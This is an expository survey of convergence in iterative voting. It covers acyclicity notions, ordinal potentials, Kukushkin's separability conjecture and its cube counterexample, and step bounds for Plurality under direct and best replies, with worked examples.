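# Acyclicity and local dominance in iterative voting

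## Revising votes as a game, and three meanings of convergence

Iterative voting is a model of group decisions in which voters see the current result and may change their ballots before it becomes final. They revise one at a time, and the process ends when nobody wants to change their ballot. Examples in Meir's survey *Iterative Voting* (2017) include committees that hold straw votes, online polls such as Doodle, and elections in which the media report opinion polls. Researchers study whether the process must end, how long it takes, and whether the outcome is good for the group.

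Suppose five colleagues use an online poll to pick a day for a meeting. Monday has two votes, Tuesday two and Wednesday one, and the earlier day wins a tie, so Monday is ahead. The colleague who voted for Wednesday prefers Tuesday to Monday, so she moves her vote to Tuesday, which now leads by three to two. Neither Monday voter can change this result alone. If Tuesday's two original supporters like that day best, the poll has settled after one change, since moving her vote again would only bring Monday back. With other preferences, somebody might have reason to respond to her change, and somebody else to respond to that, and it is not obvious that the changes would ever stop.

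Voters in this model are short-sighted. Each has fixed preferences, sees how the others currently vote, and acts as if the current round were the last. Meir argues that this is reasonable because a voter does not know what the others want or who will move next, and so cannot forecast reliably. The model fits small groups best. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016) concede in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* that with more than a handful of voters, no single voter can usefully change almost any list of ballots, so the process usually ends before anyone revises a vote.

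### Ballots, winners and replies

There are m candidates and n voters. Under Plurality, the rule of the meeting poll, a ballot names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Voters may carry different weights. There may also be fixed voters, who never change their ballots and only add a constant to the scores. If ŝ(c) is that constant for candidate c, and voter i has weight wᵢ, the score of c is

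s(c) = ŝ(c) + the sum of wᵢ over all voters i who currently vote for c.

When two candidates tie for the highest score, either a fixed order of the candidates or a random draw decides. The definitions below assume a fixed order, so there is always a single winner.

A voting rule is a function from everyone's ballots to a winner. Game theorists call such a function a game form, which has players, moves and outcomes but no preferences. Adding a strict ranking of the candidates for each voter turns the game form into a game. A state is the list of all current ballots. With n voters and m candidates, plurality has mⁿ states, so there are nine for two voters and three candidates and just over a million for ten voters and four candidates. In the truthful state, everyone votes for her real favourite.

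An improving reply is a change to one voter's ballot that produces a winner she prefers to the current one. Voters are never indifferent between two candidates, and a change that leaves the winner the same is not an improving reply. A best reply is an improving reply that produces the best winner she can bring about. Under Plurality, a direct reply is an improving reply in which she votes for the new winner. Under Veto, where a ballot counts against one candidate, it is an improving reply in which she vetoes the current winner. A best reply under Plurality may not be direct, because a voter can sometimes change the result just by taking her vote away from the current winner. A state is a Nash equilibrium if no voter has an improving reply.

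### A game with two voters

The formal study of iterative voting began in 2010 with *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, by Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, which includes the following example. Candidates a, b and c start with fixed scores of 7, 9 and 3. Voter 1 has weight 3 and voter 2 has weight 4. Each cell gives the final scores of a, b and c, in that order, and then the winner.

| Voter 1 \ Voter 2 | votes a | votes b | votes c |
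|---|---|---|---|
| **votes a** | 14, 9, 3: a | 10, 13, 3: b | 10, 9, 7: a |
| **votes b** | 11, 12, 3: b | 7, 16, 3: b | 7, 12, 7: b |
| **votes c** | 11, 9, 6: a | 7, 13, 6: b | 7, 9, 10: c |

This is only a game form. Suppose first that voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them c, a, b. The truthful state is (a, c), and a wins with 10 points. Voter 1 has her favourite. Voter 2 prefers c, but c has only 7 points even with her vote, and her other two ballots would elect either a again or b, her least favourite. So the truthful state is an equilibrium.

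The other two equilibria are (a, a) and (b, b). In (a, a) the winner is also a, and again voter 2 cannot do better. The equilibrium (b, b) is odder because both voters prefer a to b. But b has 16 points, and it still wins if only one of them stops voting for it. To change the winner they would have to move together, which the model does not allow.

In the same game form with different preferences, voter 1 ranks a, c, b and voter 2 ranks c, b, a. The truthful state is still (a, c) and a still wins, but voter 2 now likes a least. She moves her four votes from c to b, which beats a by 13 to 10. This reply is direct, and it is her best because c cannot win while voter 1 votes for a. The new state (a, b) is an equilibrium because b wins whatever voter 1 does, and any further move by voter 2 would make a win again. The only other equilibrium is (b, b), where b also wins, so these voters cannot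 settle on the truthful outcome, a victory for a.

### Cycles and potentials

The improvement graph of the game has a point for every state, and an arrow from one state to another whenever a single voter can go from the first to the second by an improving reply. Equilibria are the points without outgoing arrows, and a run of the voting process is a walk along the arrows. The table shows the whole graph for the two-voter game. The columns headed "longest" give the number of steps in the longest walk from each state.

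| State | Winner | Arrows to (first preferences) | Longest | Arrows to (second preferences) | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | a | none | 0 | (a, b) | 1 |
| (a, b) | b | (a, a), (a, c) | 1 | none | 0 |
| (a, c) | a | none | 0 | (a, b) | 1 |
| (b, a) | b | (a, a), (c, a) | 4 | (a, a), (c, a) | 5 |
| (b, b) | b | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| (b, c) | b | (a, c) | 1 | (a, c), (c, c) | 3 |
| (c, a) | a | (c, c) | 3 | (c, b), (c, c) | 4 |
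| (c, b) | b | (c, a), (c, c) | 4 | (c, c) | 3 |
| (c, c) | c | (a, c), (b, c) | 2 | (a, c) | 2 |

The arrow from (b, a) to (c, a) is an indirect reply. Voter 1 switches from b to c, so b drops from 12 points to 9 and a wins with 11. She gets the winner she wants without voting for a.

The kind of reply also affects how quickly voters reach equilibrium. In their 2010 paper, Meir and colleagues stated that voters with the first preferences reach it in at most two steps. This is correct for direct best replies, which is what they meant by "best reply" at the time. With arbitrary improving replies, the voters can take four steps, from (c, b) through (c, a), (c, c) and (b, c) to (a, c).

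Neither version of the game has a cycle, meaning a walk that returns to its starting point. In a finite game, every run ends if and only if the graph has no cycle. If there is a cycle, the voters can go round it forever. Conversely, a run that never ends must visit some state twice, because there are only finitely many states, and the steps between the two visits form a cycle.

There is a third way to put the same condition. A generalized ordinal potential is a function P that assigns a number to every state and rises with every improving reply, whoever makes it. ("Generalized" because P may also rise along changes that improve nothing for the voter who makes them.) A game with such a function has no cycle, since after going round one P would have to exceed itself. For the converse, Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, sets

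P(s) = −(length of the longest path from s).

Without cycles, no walk can repeat a state, so each state s has a longest path starting from it, and P(s) is minus the length of that path. If an arrow leads from s to t, putting s in front of the longest path from t gives a path from s that is one step longer, so P(t) > P(s). Negating the "longest" columns of the table therefore gives potentials for the two versions of the game.

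So a potential exists precisely when the process always stops. This is useful because it is often easier to find a quantity that every improving reply moves in the same direction than to search a graph of a million states for cycles. The equivalence holds for elections because they have finitely many states. In infinite games, as Kukushkin (2010) points out in *On continuous ordinal potential games*, the absence of cycles guarantees neither a potential nor an end to every run.

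### Who moves, and with which reply

Most voting rules have cycles for some preferences, so it matters how the next move is chosen. Game theorists model this choice with a scheduler. *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Apt and Simon, 2012) uses a scheduler that picks only which player moves. Meir and colleagues use an agent scheduler to pick the voter and an action scheduler to pick one of her improving replies. This division suits voting because a committee can seldom control when its members revise their votes, but members might well follow some habit in how they revise them.

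Three meanings of convergence result.

- A game is strongly acyclic if it has no cycle of improving replies at all. Every run ends, whoever moves and whichever improving reply she makes. The usual name is the finite improvement property, or FIP.
- A game is order-free acyclic, or has restricted-FIP, if some restriction on the voters' choice of reply makes every run end, whatever the order in which they move.
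- A game is weakly acyclic if from every state at least one path of improving replies leads to an equilibrium.

Strong acyclicity implies order-free acyclicity, which implies weak acyclicity, which implies that an equilibrium exists. A restriction on voters' replies must leave at least one improving reply to any voter who has one. Otherwise, a rule that forbade all changes would make every process converge at once, and order-free acyclicity would hold trivially. For the same reason, Meir excludes the rule that a voter moves only for candidates at least three places above the current winner in her ranking. Such a voter may stay put even when she has improving replies, so the process may stop at a state that is not an equilibrium.

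None of the converse implications holds. Apt and Simon give a small game that separates the first two notions. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Each cell shows which player, if either, gets a point.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | player 2 | player 1 | player 2 |
| **B** | player 1 | player 2 | nobody |

From (T, L) player 1 moves to B, player 2 answers with C, player 1 goes back to T, and player 2 can go back to L. These moves form a cycle, and only one player has an improving reply at each of its four states, so changing the order of moves cannot break it. But at (T, C) player 2 has two equally good replies, L and R, and choosing R leads to (T, R), which is an equilibrium. If she always chooses R there, every run ends, so the game is order-free acyclic but not strongly acyclic.

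A game that Milchtaich draws as a cube shows the gap between order-free and weak acyclicity. It has three players with two strategies each, and its eight states are the corners of the cube. Six of the states form a cycle, and at three of these six another player can leave the cycle by moving to the equilibrium. Some path leads to the equilibrium from every state, so the game is weakly acyclic. It is not order-free acyclic, because a player with two strategies never has more than one improving reply. Restricting the choice of replies therefore cannot remove the cycle, and some orders of moves keep the players on it forever.

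Restricting players to best replies can prevent convergence, even though it seems the natural restriction to try. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) reproduces a two-player game in which best replies cycle forever. The only way out of the cycle starts with a reply that improves on the current strategy but is not the best available.

Weak acyclicity guarantees only that a path to an equilibrium exists from every state, but this is enough for convergence when moves are random. Suppose that at every step each available improving reply has probability at least p, and that from every state some path of at most L steps leads to an equilibrium. The process then reaches an equilibrium within any L steps with probability at least pᴸ. The probability that it is still going after kL steps is at most (1 − pᴸ)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. A poll whose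 participants log in at random times will therefore settle eventually, though it may take a long time.

All three notions apply to voting rules as well as to games. A rule has one of the properties if every game that results from it, for every combination of preferences, has that property. This is a much stronger requirement, so a game that has one property but lacks another does not necessarily lead to a rule that does the same. In 2011 Kukushkin knew of no game form that was weakly but not order-free acyclic, but variants of Plurality later provided an example.

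Convergence can also be required from every starting state or only from the truthful state, where all ballots are sincere. The second requirement is weaker, since a rule can meet it and still have cycles, as long as no path from the truthful state leads into them. The truthful state is a reasonable starting point because voters who know little about each other have no obvious reason to begin with anything but a sincere vote, and they can always revise it. But the guarantee no longer applies if even one voter starts with a miscalculated ballot.

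### Where the theory comes from

The idea of players responding to each other in turn long predates game theory. In 1838 Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined two owners of identical mineral springs who sell to the same market. One sets an output, the other picks its most profitable output in response, the first adjusts, and so on. Under Cournot's assumptions about demand, the adjustments shrink and the owners approach the one pair of outputs that neither wants to change.

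The modern vocabulary dates from the 1990s. Young's work on how conventions evolve (1993) contains essentially the notion of weak acyclicity, though his graph also includes moves between equally good best replies. Monderer and Shapley (1996) introduced the finite improvement property and related it to potentials. They had in mind congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources such as roads and care how many others choose the same one. Also in 1996, Milchtaich showed that cycles can appear when players differ in how much crowding bothers them, but that a path to equilibrium still exists in important cases.

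In *Acyclicity of improvements in finite game forms*, Kukushkin extended the question from games to game forms, looking for rules under which improvements converge whatever the players want. This work also introduced restrictions on replies. Apt and Simon added schedulers. The voting literature developed largely separately. The 2010 paper studied Plurality without using the game-form framework, and Meir and colleagues restated the results on particular voting rules in Kukushkin's terms only in 2016.

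### Why a general test rarely helps

A condition that is simple to check would remove the need for a new proof for every voting rule. Deciding directly whether a game is weakly acyclic is PSPACE-complete for games with a compact description, so nobody expects a fast general method. Fabrikant and colleagues therefore looked for sufficient conditions. Their theorem concerns subgames, which are formed by removing some strategies from some players. If every subgame has exactly one equilibrium, the game is weakly acyclic, and the players can reach the equilibrium through best replies alone. Milchtaich's cube satisfies this condition.

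Voting games almost never have a unique equilibrium in every subgame. Under Plurality with three or more voters of equal weight and no fixed voters, no single voter can change the result when everyone votes for the same candidate. Each of the m unanimous states is therefore an equilibrium, however much the voters dislike the winner, so uniqueness already fails in the full game.

It also fails in the smallest subgames. If voter 1 in the two-voter table has only the ballot a and voter 2 can choose between a and c, then a wins either way, so voter 2 is indifferent and both states are equilibria. The same happens wherever a voter has two ballots that lead to the same winner. A voting rule could pass the test only if every change to a single ballot, in every state, changed the winner, and nobody would want such a rule. The two-voter game has no cycles under either set of preferences, so we can't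 infer from its failure on the test whether it converges.

The weaker condition that every subgame has at least one equilibrium is enough to make a two-player game weakly acyclic. But Takahashi and Yamamori found games with three players and three strategies each that meet this condition and are not weakly acyclic.

Apt and Simon's condition has a similar problem. They delete strategies that are never a best response to anything the others might do, then repeat the deletion in the smaller game. If only equilibria remain at the end, the original game is weakly acyclic. Meir and colleagues thought it unclear whether this could help with common voting rules. It cannot help with Plurality when there are three or more voters of equal weight. When all the others back one candidate, a voter's ballot makes no difference, so each of her possible ballots is a best response and the procedure deletes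 nothing.

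## Voting rules with no cycles at all

Under a strongly acyclic voting rule, voters can revise their ballots in any order and with any improving replies, and the process always stops, whatever their preferences. Dictatorship is the obvious example. If only voter 1's ballot counts, only she ever has an improving reply, and she never returns to a winner she has left for a better one. It is less clear whether any rule that gives power to more than one voter has the same property.

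### Ordinal potentials and dictatorship

An ordinal potential must meet a stricter condition than a generalized one. It rises when a voter changes her ballot if and only if the change gives her a winner she prefers. If the winner stays the same, neither the change nor its reversal gives her a winner she prefers, so an ordinal potential must have the same value in both states.

Kukushkin proved that a game form guarantees an ordinal potential for all preferences if and only if it is a dictatorship. Meir and colleagues explain that "dictatorship" here means that at most one voter can affect the outcome.

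The game with two voters and fixed scores of 7, 9 and 3 shows how much stricter the condition is. With the first set of preferences (a, b, c for voter 1 and c, a, b for voter 2) it has no cycle, but consider the following round trip:

(a, a) → (c, a) → (c, c) → (a, c) → (a, a).

Candidate a wins in both of the first two states, so an ordinal potential would have the same value in both. It would then rise when voter 2 makes c the winner, and rise again when voter 1 makes a the winner again. The last change returns to the first state and leaves a as the winner, so the potential would stay level and the first state would need two different values, a contradiction. A generalized potential avoids this because it may fall along the first change. One example is minus the length of the longest path, which goes from 0 to −3, then to −2, 0 and 0.

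Round trips of this kind are also enough to prove the theorem. A dictatorship has an ordinal potential, namely the number of candidates the dictator ranks below the winner. For the other direction, take two voters with two ballots each, keep everyone else's ballots fixed, and suppose that the winner in the resulting four states depends on both voters. Each voter moves twice in a round trip through these states, and we want preferences under which neither move makes her worse off. If her first move changes the winner from p to q, she must rank q above p. Her second move can conflict with this only if it changes the winner from q back to p. But then her ballot alone decides between p and q, so the other voter has no influence, which contradicts our assumption. Suitable preferences therefore exist for both voters, and at least one of the four moves is a strict improvement, so there is no ordinal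 potential.

We still need to show that every rule except a dictatorship contains four such states. Suppose a rule does not, and some voter can change the winner from p to q by switching between two ballots. If another voter changes her ballot, the same switch must still change the winner from p to q, since otherwise the winner would depend on both voters' ballots. The same argument applies to each of the other voters, so their ballots never matter.

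None of this excludes rules that have only a generalized ordinal potential, and that is all strong acyclicity requires.

### Electing the first candidate anyone ranks top

Meir and colleagues give an example from Kukushkin's work. The rule fixes an order of the candidates, say a, b, c, and elects the first one whom at least one voter ranks top. Only each voter's top choice matters, so a ballot can name a single candidate. Candidate a wins if anyone votes for a, b wins if someone votes for b and nobody votes for a, and c wins only if everyone votes for c.

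Suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates c, b, a, voter 2 ranks them c, a, b, and voter 3 ranks them a, b, c. The table shows one run from a non-truthful state.

| Ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | voter 1 moves from a to c |
| c, b, c | b | voter 2 moves from b to c |
| c, c, c | c | voter 3 moves from c to a |
| c, c, a | a | none |

Candidate a loses and later wins again, but no state repeats. In the last state, voter 3's favourite, a, wins, and the other voters cannot change that while she votes for a.

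The same fact rules out cycles in general. Suppose there were a cycle in which *a* sometimes wins. The voter who makes *a* the winner is the only one voting for *a*, because otherwise *a* would already have been winning. Nobody else can change the winner while she votes for *a*, so she must also make the next move, to a winner she likes even better. She could have made both moves as one improving reply. Replacing them with that reply wherever *a* wins gives a shorter cycle in which only *b* and *c* win. But the voter who changes the winner from *c* to *b* is then the only one voting for *b*. Only she could bring *c* back, and she prefers *b*, so there is no cycle. With more than three candidates, we can remove candidates from the supposed cycle one at a time, in the fixed order.

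This rule is unsuitable for a large electorate because one vote for a outweighs a million for b. With two voters of equal weight and no fixed voters, however, it is the same as Plurality with ties going to the earlier candidate.

### Appointing a dictator for the day

Another example is the direct kingmaker rule, which Meir takes from a 1984 work by Dutta. Voter 1 appoints one of the other voters, and the candidate on that voter's ballot wins. Only voter 1 and the appointed voter can have improving replies. Each of the other voters changes her ballot only while she is appointed, and each time she switches to a candidate she ranks higher. With m candidates, she can move at most m − 1 times in the whole run. After the last move by any of these voters, only voter 1 can still move, and a single voter's improving replies cannot form a cycle.

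The kingmaker rule can be treated as a game of perfect information, in which players choose in turn and see all earlier choices. Voter 1 chooses first and her appointee second. Milchtaich restates a 1999 theorem of Kukushkin's that such a game has no cycles of improving replies if each player has only one point at which she might have to choose, and the kingmaker rule meets this condition.

The limit to one decision point is essential. Suppose voter 1 picks one of two shortlists, {a, d} or {b, c}, and voter 2 names a favourite from each. Voter 1 prefers b to a and d to c, while voter 2 prefers c to b and a to d. At first voter 1 picks {a, d} and voter 2 names a and b, so a wins.

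1. Voter 1 switches to the other shortlist, and b wins.
2. Voter 2 changes her ballot to d and c, and c wins.
3. Voter 1 switches back, and d wins.
4. Voter 2 returns to a and b, and a wins again.

Each time voter 2 moves, she also changes her choice from the shortlist that is not in use. This has no immediate effect, but it gives voter 1 a reason to switch. Milchtaich notes that there are no cycles if players don't change such unused choices. But this condition restricts the players' replies, so the rule itself is only order-free acyclic.

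### Separable rules and Kukushkin's conjecture

Besides the question whether weak acyclicity implies order-free acyclicity, Kukushkin left one about the form that a strongly acyclic rule can take.

A game form is separable if we can attach one candidate to each ballot of each voter so that the winner is always a candidate attached to one of the ballots cast. Formally, there is a function gᵢ for each voter i such that

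f(a₁, …, aₙ) is one of g₁(a₁), …, gₙ(aₙ)

in every state. Plurality without fixed voters is separable, since the winner always has at least one vote. So are dictatorships, the first-top-ranked rule and the kingmaker rule.

Boros, Čepek and Gurvich (2017), in *Separable discrete functions*, give a small game form that is not separable:

| | Ballot 1 | Ballot 2 | Ballot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ballot x** | a | b | c |
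| **Ballot y** | b | c | a |

No candidate appears twice in any row or column, so a candidate attached to a ballot can account for only one of the six cells. There are five ballots, so at least one cell is left over. If there are no more candidates than voters, however, every rule is separable, because we can attach the first candidate to all of voter 1's ballots, the second to all of voter 2's, and so on.

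Kukushkin conjectured that every strongly acyclic game form is separable, and this is true for two voters. The proof uses the four-move round trips from the dictatorship theorem. If the winner changes at every move, we can choose preferences that make all four moves improving replies, which creates a cycle. So in a strongly acyclic game form for two voters, every two-by-two part of the table must have a row or a column with a single winner. Boros, Gurvich and colleagues (2008), in *Acyclic or totally tight, two-person game forms; characterization and main properties*, call such game forms totally tight. They proved that with two voters this condition is also sufficient for strong acyclicity, and that it implies separability.

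The condition is easy to check. In the game form with fixed scores of 7, 9 and 3, the winners in columns a, b and c are a, b, a in row a; b, b, b in row b; and a, b, c in row c. Of the nine two-by-two parts, six include row b, which has a single winner. The other three combine rows a and c, and each includes column a or column b, where both rows have the same winner. So this game form has no cycle under any of the 36 combinations of preferences, and we don't need to draw a graph for each one.

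The conjecture also holds if coalitions may move. In a coalitional improvement, several voters change their ballots together and all of them prefer the new winner. Kukushkin showed that if such improvements always lead to a state that no coalition wants to leave, the game form is either dictatorial or a choice between two outcomes, and both kinds are separable. But ruling out coalitional cycles is a much stronger condition than ruling out cycles of individual replies, so the result did not settle the original conjecture.

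### A counterexample on a cube

Meir and colleagues refuted the conjecture for 20 or more voters. Each of the n voters in their construction has only two ballots, x and y, so the 2ⁿ states are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. The distance between two corners is the number of voters whose ballots differ, and two corners are neighbours if their distance is 1. There are 2n + 1 candidates, a¹, …, a²ⁿ and z.

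The construction uses 2n corners drawn independently at random. Candidate a¹ wins at the first of these corners, a² at the second, and so on, while z wins everywhere else. With 20 voters, 40 of the 1,048,576 corners are drawn.

The construction works if every two special corners are at least 3 apart. Fewer than n² corners lie within distance 2 of any given one, so two randomly drawn corners are that close with probability less than n²/2ⁿ. There are fewer than (2n)² pairs to consider. The probability that at least one pair is too close is therefore below

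(2n)² × n²/2ⁿ = 4n⁴/2ⁿ.

At n = 20 this is 640,000 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.61, and it falls further as n grows. (The 2016 text gives the bound as 4n²/2ⁿ, but the corrected bound is still small enough for the proof.) Since the probability of failure is below 1, at least one choice of corners succeeds. This argument uses the probabilistic method, which proves that something exists without producing an example.

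For any such choice, an improving reply has to change the winner, so it must enter or leave a special corner. Getting from one special corner to another takes at least three steps and passes through two neighbouring corners where z wins. The step between those two corners does not change the winner, so no voter makes it. A run can therefore involve only one special corner. If a voter leaves that corner because she prefers z, only she could move back, and she has no reason to. Every run therefore ends after at most two steps, whatever the voters' preferences.

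The rule is not separable because it can elect 2n + 1 different candidates. The n voters have 2n ballots between them, so a separable rule could elect at most 2n.

Meir and colleagues add that there is an explicit construction for seven voters, based on Hamming's 1950 error-correcting code. That code consists of 16 strings of seven binary digits, any two of which differ in at least three places. The construction needs only 14 of these strings as special corners. It cannot work with fewer than seven voters. Special corners at distance 3 or more have no neighbours in common, so with six voters each one and its six neighbours take up 7 of the 64 corners. At most 9 special corners would fit, and the construction needs 12. This argument therefore leaves the conjecture open for three to six voters.

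The counterexample is useless as a voting rule, because z wins almost regardless of how anyone votes. It avoids cycles by giving voters hardly any chance to change the result. It matters for the theory because it shows that separability is not necessary for strong acyclicity.

### Three or more voters

Total tightness does not fill the gap. With more than two voters, the condition treats one voter as the row player and all the others as a single column player who sets all their ballots at once. Boros and colleagues proved that if every two-by-two part of every such table has a constant row or column, the game form is separable for any number of voters. The cube rule is not separable, so it must fail the condition. It fails when a voter's ballot differs between two special corners. If she chooses between her two ballots and the others jointly choose between their two lists of ballots, the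 special candidates win in two opposite cells of the table and z wins in the other two. This would give a cycle if the others could move together, but voters who move one at a time cannot follow it.

With seven or more voters, a rule can be strongly acyclic without being totally tight. Total tightness doesn't guarantee acyclicity either, since Boros and colleagues cite a totally tight game form for three players that has cycles. Total tightness is quick to check, but deciding whether a game form is separable is NP-complete for four or more players, so a fast general test for separability is unlikely.

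In his 2017 survey, Meir called the characterisation of all strongly acyclic voting rules an important and nontrivial problem. Most of the common rules are not strongly acyclic because, as Meir and colleagues note, it is easy to find preferences that produce a cycle.

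## Plurality with ties broken by a fixed order

Plurality has no cycles with two voters of equal weight and no fixed voters, but adding a single vote that never changes can create one.

### A cycle of best replies

In an example by Meir and colleagues, the candidates are a, b and c, ties go to the earlier letter, and a has one fixed vote. Voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, and voter 2 ranks them c, b, a.

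| Ballots of voters 1 and 2 | Scores of a, b, c | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c | 1, 1, 1 | a | voter 2 moves from c to b |
| b, b | 1, 2, 0 | b | voter 1 moves from b to c |
| c, b | 1, 1, 1 | a | voter 2 moves from b to c |
| c, c | 1, 0, 2 | c | voter 1 moves from c to b |

The last change leads back to the first row, and all four changes are best replies. Voter 2 moves to c when her vote can make c win, and otherwise settles for b. Voter 1's two replies are indirect, because each makes her favourite, a, win without her voting for it. Each time, she moves her vote from the winner to the candidate with no votes, and a wins the resulting three-way tie.

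If voter 1 voted for a in the second row, a would lead b by two votes to one. Voter 2 could not change that, and the process would end.

The fixed vote keeps the example small but is not necessary. A third voter who votes for a, and whom the scheduler never picks, can replace it. Plurality can therefore cycle with only three equal voters and no fixed votes.

The truthful state of this game is (a, c), which is an equilibrium, so voters who start by voting truthfully never reach the cycle. Meir and colleagues therefore add a third voter and a fourth candidate, d. Candidates a, b and c now have two fixed votes each. Voters 1 and 3 both rank the candidates d, a, b, c, and voter 2 ranks them c, b, a, d. The run in the next table starts from the truthful state.

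| Ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 | Scores of a, b, c, d | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, c, d | 2, 2, 3, 2 | c | voter 1 moves from d to b |
| b, c, d | 2, 3, 3, 1 | b | voter 3 moves from d to a |
| b, c, a | 3, 3, 3, 0 | a | voter 2 moves from c to b |
| b, b, a | 3, 4, 2, 0 | b | voter 1 moves from b to c |
| c, b, a | 3, 3, 3, 0 | a | voter 2 moves from b to c |
| c, c, a | 3, 2, 4, 0 | c | voter 1 moves from c to b |

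The last change leads back to the third row. From there voters 1 and 2 repeat the four-step cycle, and voter 3's vote for a serves as the single fixed vote.

Voter 1's first move is an improving reply, since she prefers b to c, but it is not her best reply. She likes a even more, and if she had voted for it, a would have beaten c on the tie-break and the run would have ended at once. Meir and colleagues describe her move as a best reply and conclude that best replies can cycle even from the truthful state. That conclusion is mistaken, because Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013) proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?* that sequences of best replies from the truthful state always end.

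### Three kinds of move

An improving reply under Plurality takes one of three forms.

- In a loser-to-winner move, the voter deserts a losing candidate and votes for the new winner.
- In a winner-to-winner move, she deserts the current winner and votes for the new one.
- In a winner-to-loser move, she deserts the current winner for a candidate who still loses, and a third candidate wins.

There is no fourth form, because if a voter moves from one loser to another who still loses, the old winner still wins. Meir and colleagues number the three forms 1, 2 and 3 in this order, but some papers swap 2 and 3. Winner-to-loser moves are the indirect replies. In the two-voter cycle, voter 1 makes only indirect replies and voter 2 makes only loser-to-winner moves.

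A voter never needs an indirect reply. Suppose she can make c the winner by moving her vote to a candidate x other than c. If she votes for c instead, c has one more vote, x has one fewer and the other scores stay the same, so c still wins. Any voter with an improving reply therefore has a direct one with the same result. In particular, exactly one of her best replies is direct, because a direct reply is a vote for the candidate it makes the winner.

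So voters who restrict themselves to direct replies can still bring about any outcome they otherwise could, and order-free acyclicity allows this restriction. The restriction is mild, because it only requires a voter who wants to make a candidate win to vote for that candidate.

### Why direct replies always end

Meir and colleagues proved that if all votes count equally, every run of direct replies ends, from any starting state and in any order of moves. Plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order is therefore order-free acyclic.

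For the proof it helps to build the tie-breaking into the scores. Let L(c) be the place of candidate c in the tie-breaking order, and define the adjusted score of c as

s(c) + (m − L(c))/(m + 1).

With three candidates, a gets an extra half vote, b an extra quarter and c nothing. The extra amount is always less than one vote, so it only breaks ties. No two candidates have the same adjusted score, and the candidate with the highest score wins.

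Now suppose a voter makes a loser-to-winner move from x to y. Let w be the winner just before the move, and S its adjusted score then. Candidate x was behind w and has just lost a vote, so x now has less than S − 1. Both w, whose votes have not changed, and y, who has overtaken w, have at least S. From here on, two statements remain true as long as everyone makes direct replies.

1. Candidate x gains no votes, and so stays below S − 1.
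2. Among the other candidates, either one has at least S + 1 or two have at least S.

Suppose both statements hold at some point, and the next voter moves from d to the new winner e. Whichever candidate d is, some candidate other than x still has at least S after d loses a vote, by statement 2. Even with an extra vote, x would have less than S and would lose, so e cannot be x and statement 1 still holds.

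Statement 2 has two cases. In the first, one candidate has at least S + 1. If this candidate is not d, there is nothing to show. If it is d, then d still has at least S, and e has overtaken d, so two candidates now have at least S. In the second case, two candidates have at least S, and only the case where d is one of them needs an argument. If e is the other, e now has at least S + 1. If e is a third candidate, e must have beaten the other one, so both e and that other candidate have at least S.

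It follows that a candidate whom a voter leaves in a loser-to-winner move can never win again, and that the winning score never falls below S. This score can drop by one vote when a supporter leaves the winner, but only if it was above S.

In the two-voter cycle, voter 2 first moves from c to b while a is winning, so S is 1.5. If voter 1 replied directly by voting for a, then a would have 2.5 and c would stay at 0. Voter 1's indirect reply instead gives c back the vote that voter 2 just withdrew, which breaks statement 1. It also leaves a as the only candidate with 1.5 or more, which breaks statement 2, and c can win again.

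A voter who leaves x in a loser-to-winner move cannot return to x with a direct reply. Each of these moves therefore starts from a different candidate, and she can make at most m − 1 of them. A winner-to-winner move switches her vote from the old winner to a new one she prefers, so she can make at most m − 1 of these before she has to make a loser-to-winner move.

The proof depends on all votes having equal weight, because a heavy voter could lift x from below S − 1 to first place in a single move.

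### How many steps a run can take

Meir and colleagues use these facts to derive a bound of m²n² steps. Once a voter has left a losing candidate, that candidate can only lose votes, and it has at most n to lose. With m candidates, there are therefore at most mn loser-to-winner moves in total. Between one of these moves and the next, each of the n voters can make at most m − 1 winner-to-winner moves, and multiplying gives the bound.

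Counting each voter's moves separately gives a much smaller number. Her loser-to-winner moves, of which there are at most m − 1, divide her other moves into at most m stretches, and each stretch contains at most m − 1 moves. She therefore makes at most

(m − 1) + m(m − 1) = m² − 1

moves, and the run takes at most (m² − 1)n steps. With ten voters and four candidates, the bound of Meir and colleagues is 1,600 and this one is 150.

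Runs are shorter still if every direct reply is also a best reply. For this case, Reyhani and Wilson's *Best Reply Dynamics for Scoring Rules* gives a bound of m + (m − 1)n steps, again from any starting state. The proof tracks the set of contenders, where a contender is a candidate who is winning now or would win if one voter moved from the current winner to her.

Under direct replies, no candidate ever joins the set of contenders. Suppose a voter moves from d to e, and c is a contender afterwards. Then c would win if she moved her vote on from e to c, which leads to the same state as moving it straight from d to c. If d was winning, c was already a contender by definition. If d was losing, c could have won with a vote taken from a loser. It could then also have won with a vote taken from the winner, since that lowers the winner's score too, so c was again already a contender.

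The same comparison shows that the contenders after a voter's move are exactly the candidates she could have made win with that move. If she made a best reply, she now votes for her favourite contender. Any candidate she later makes win must come from the same set, so she likes that candidate less than the one she votes for now. From her first best direct reply onwards, her ballot therefore only moves down her ranking. It never reaches her least favourite candidate, because making that candidate win is never an improvement. So she moves at most m − 1 times, and all the voters together move at most (m − 1)n times.

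Reyhani and Wilson get their slightly larger bound from a different count, which has a gap. They allow at most m loser-to-winner moves in the whole run, one for each candidate who drops out of contention, but several voters can leave the same candidate. For example, suppose b and c have ten fixed votes each and six voters rank a first, of whom three prefer b to c and three prefer c to b. Candidate b wins the initial tie. A voter who prefers c moves from a to c, then one who prefers b moves from a to b, and they keep alternating until all six have left a. That makes six loser-to-winner moves with only three candidates. The bound is still correct, because each voter's ballot moves down that voter's ranking, which implies a smaller bound.

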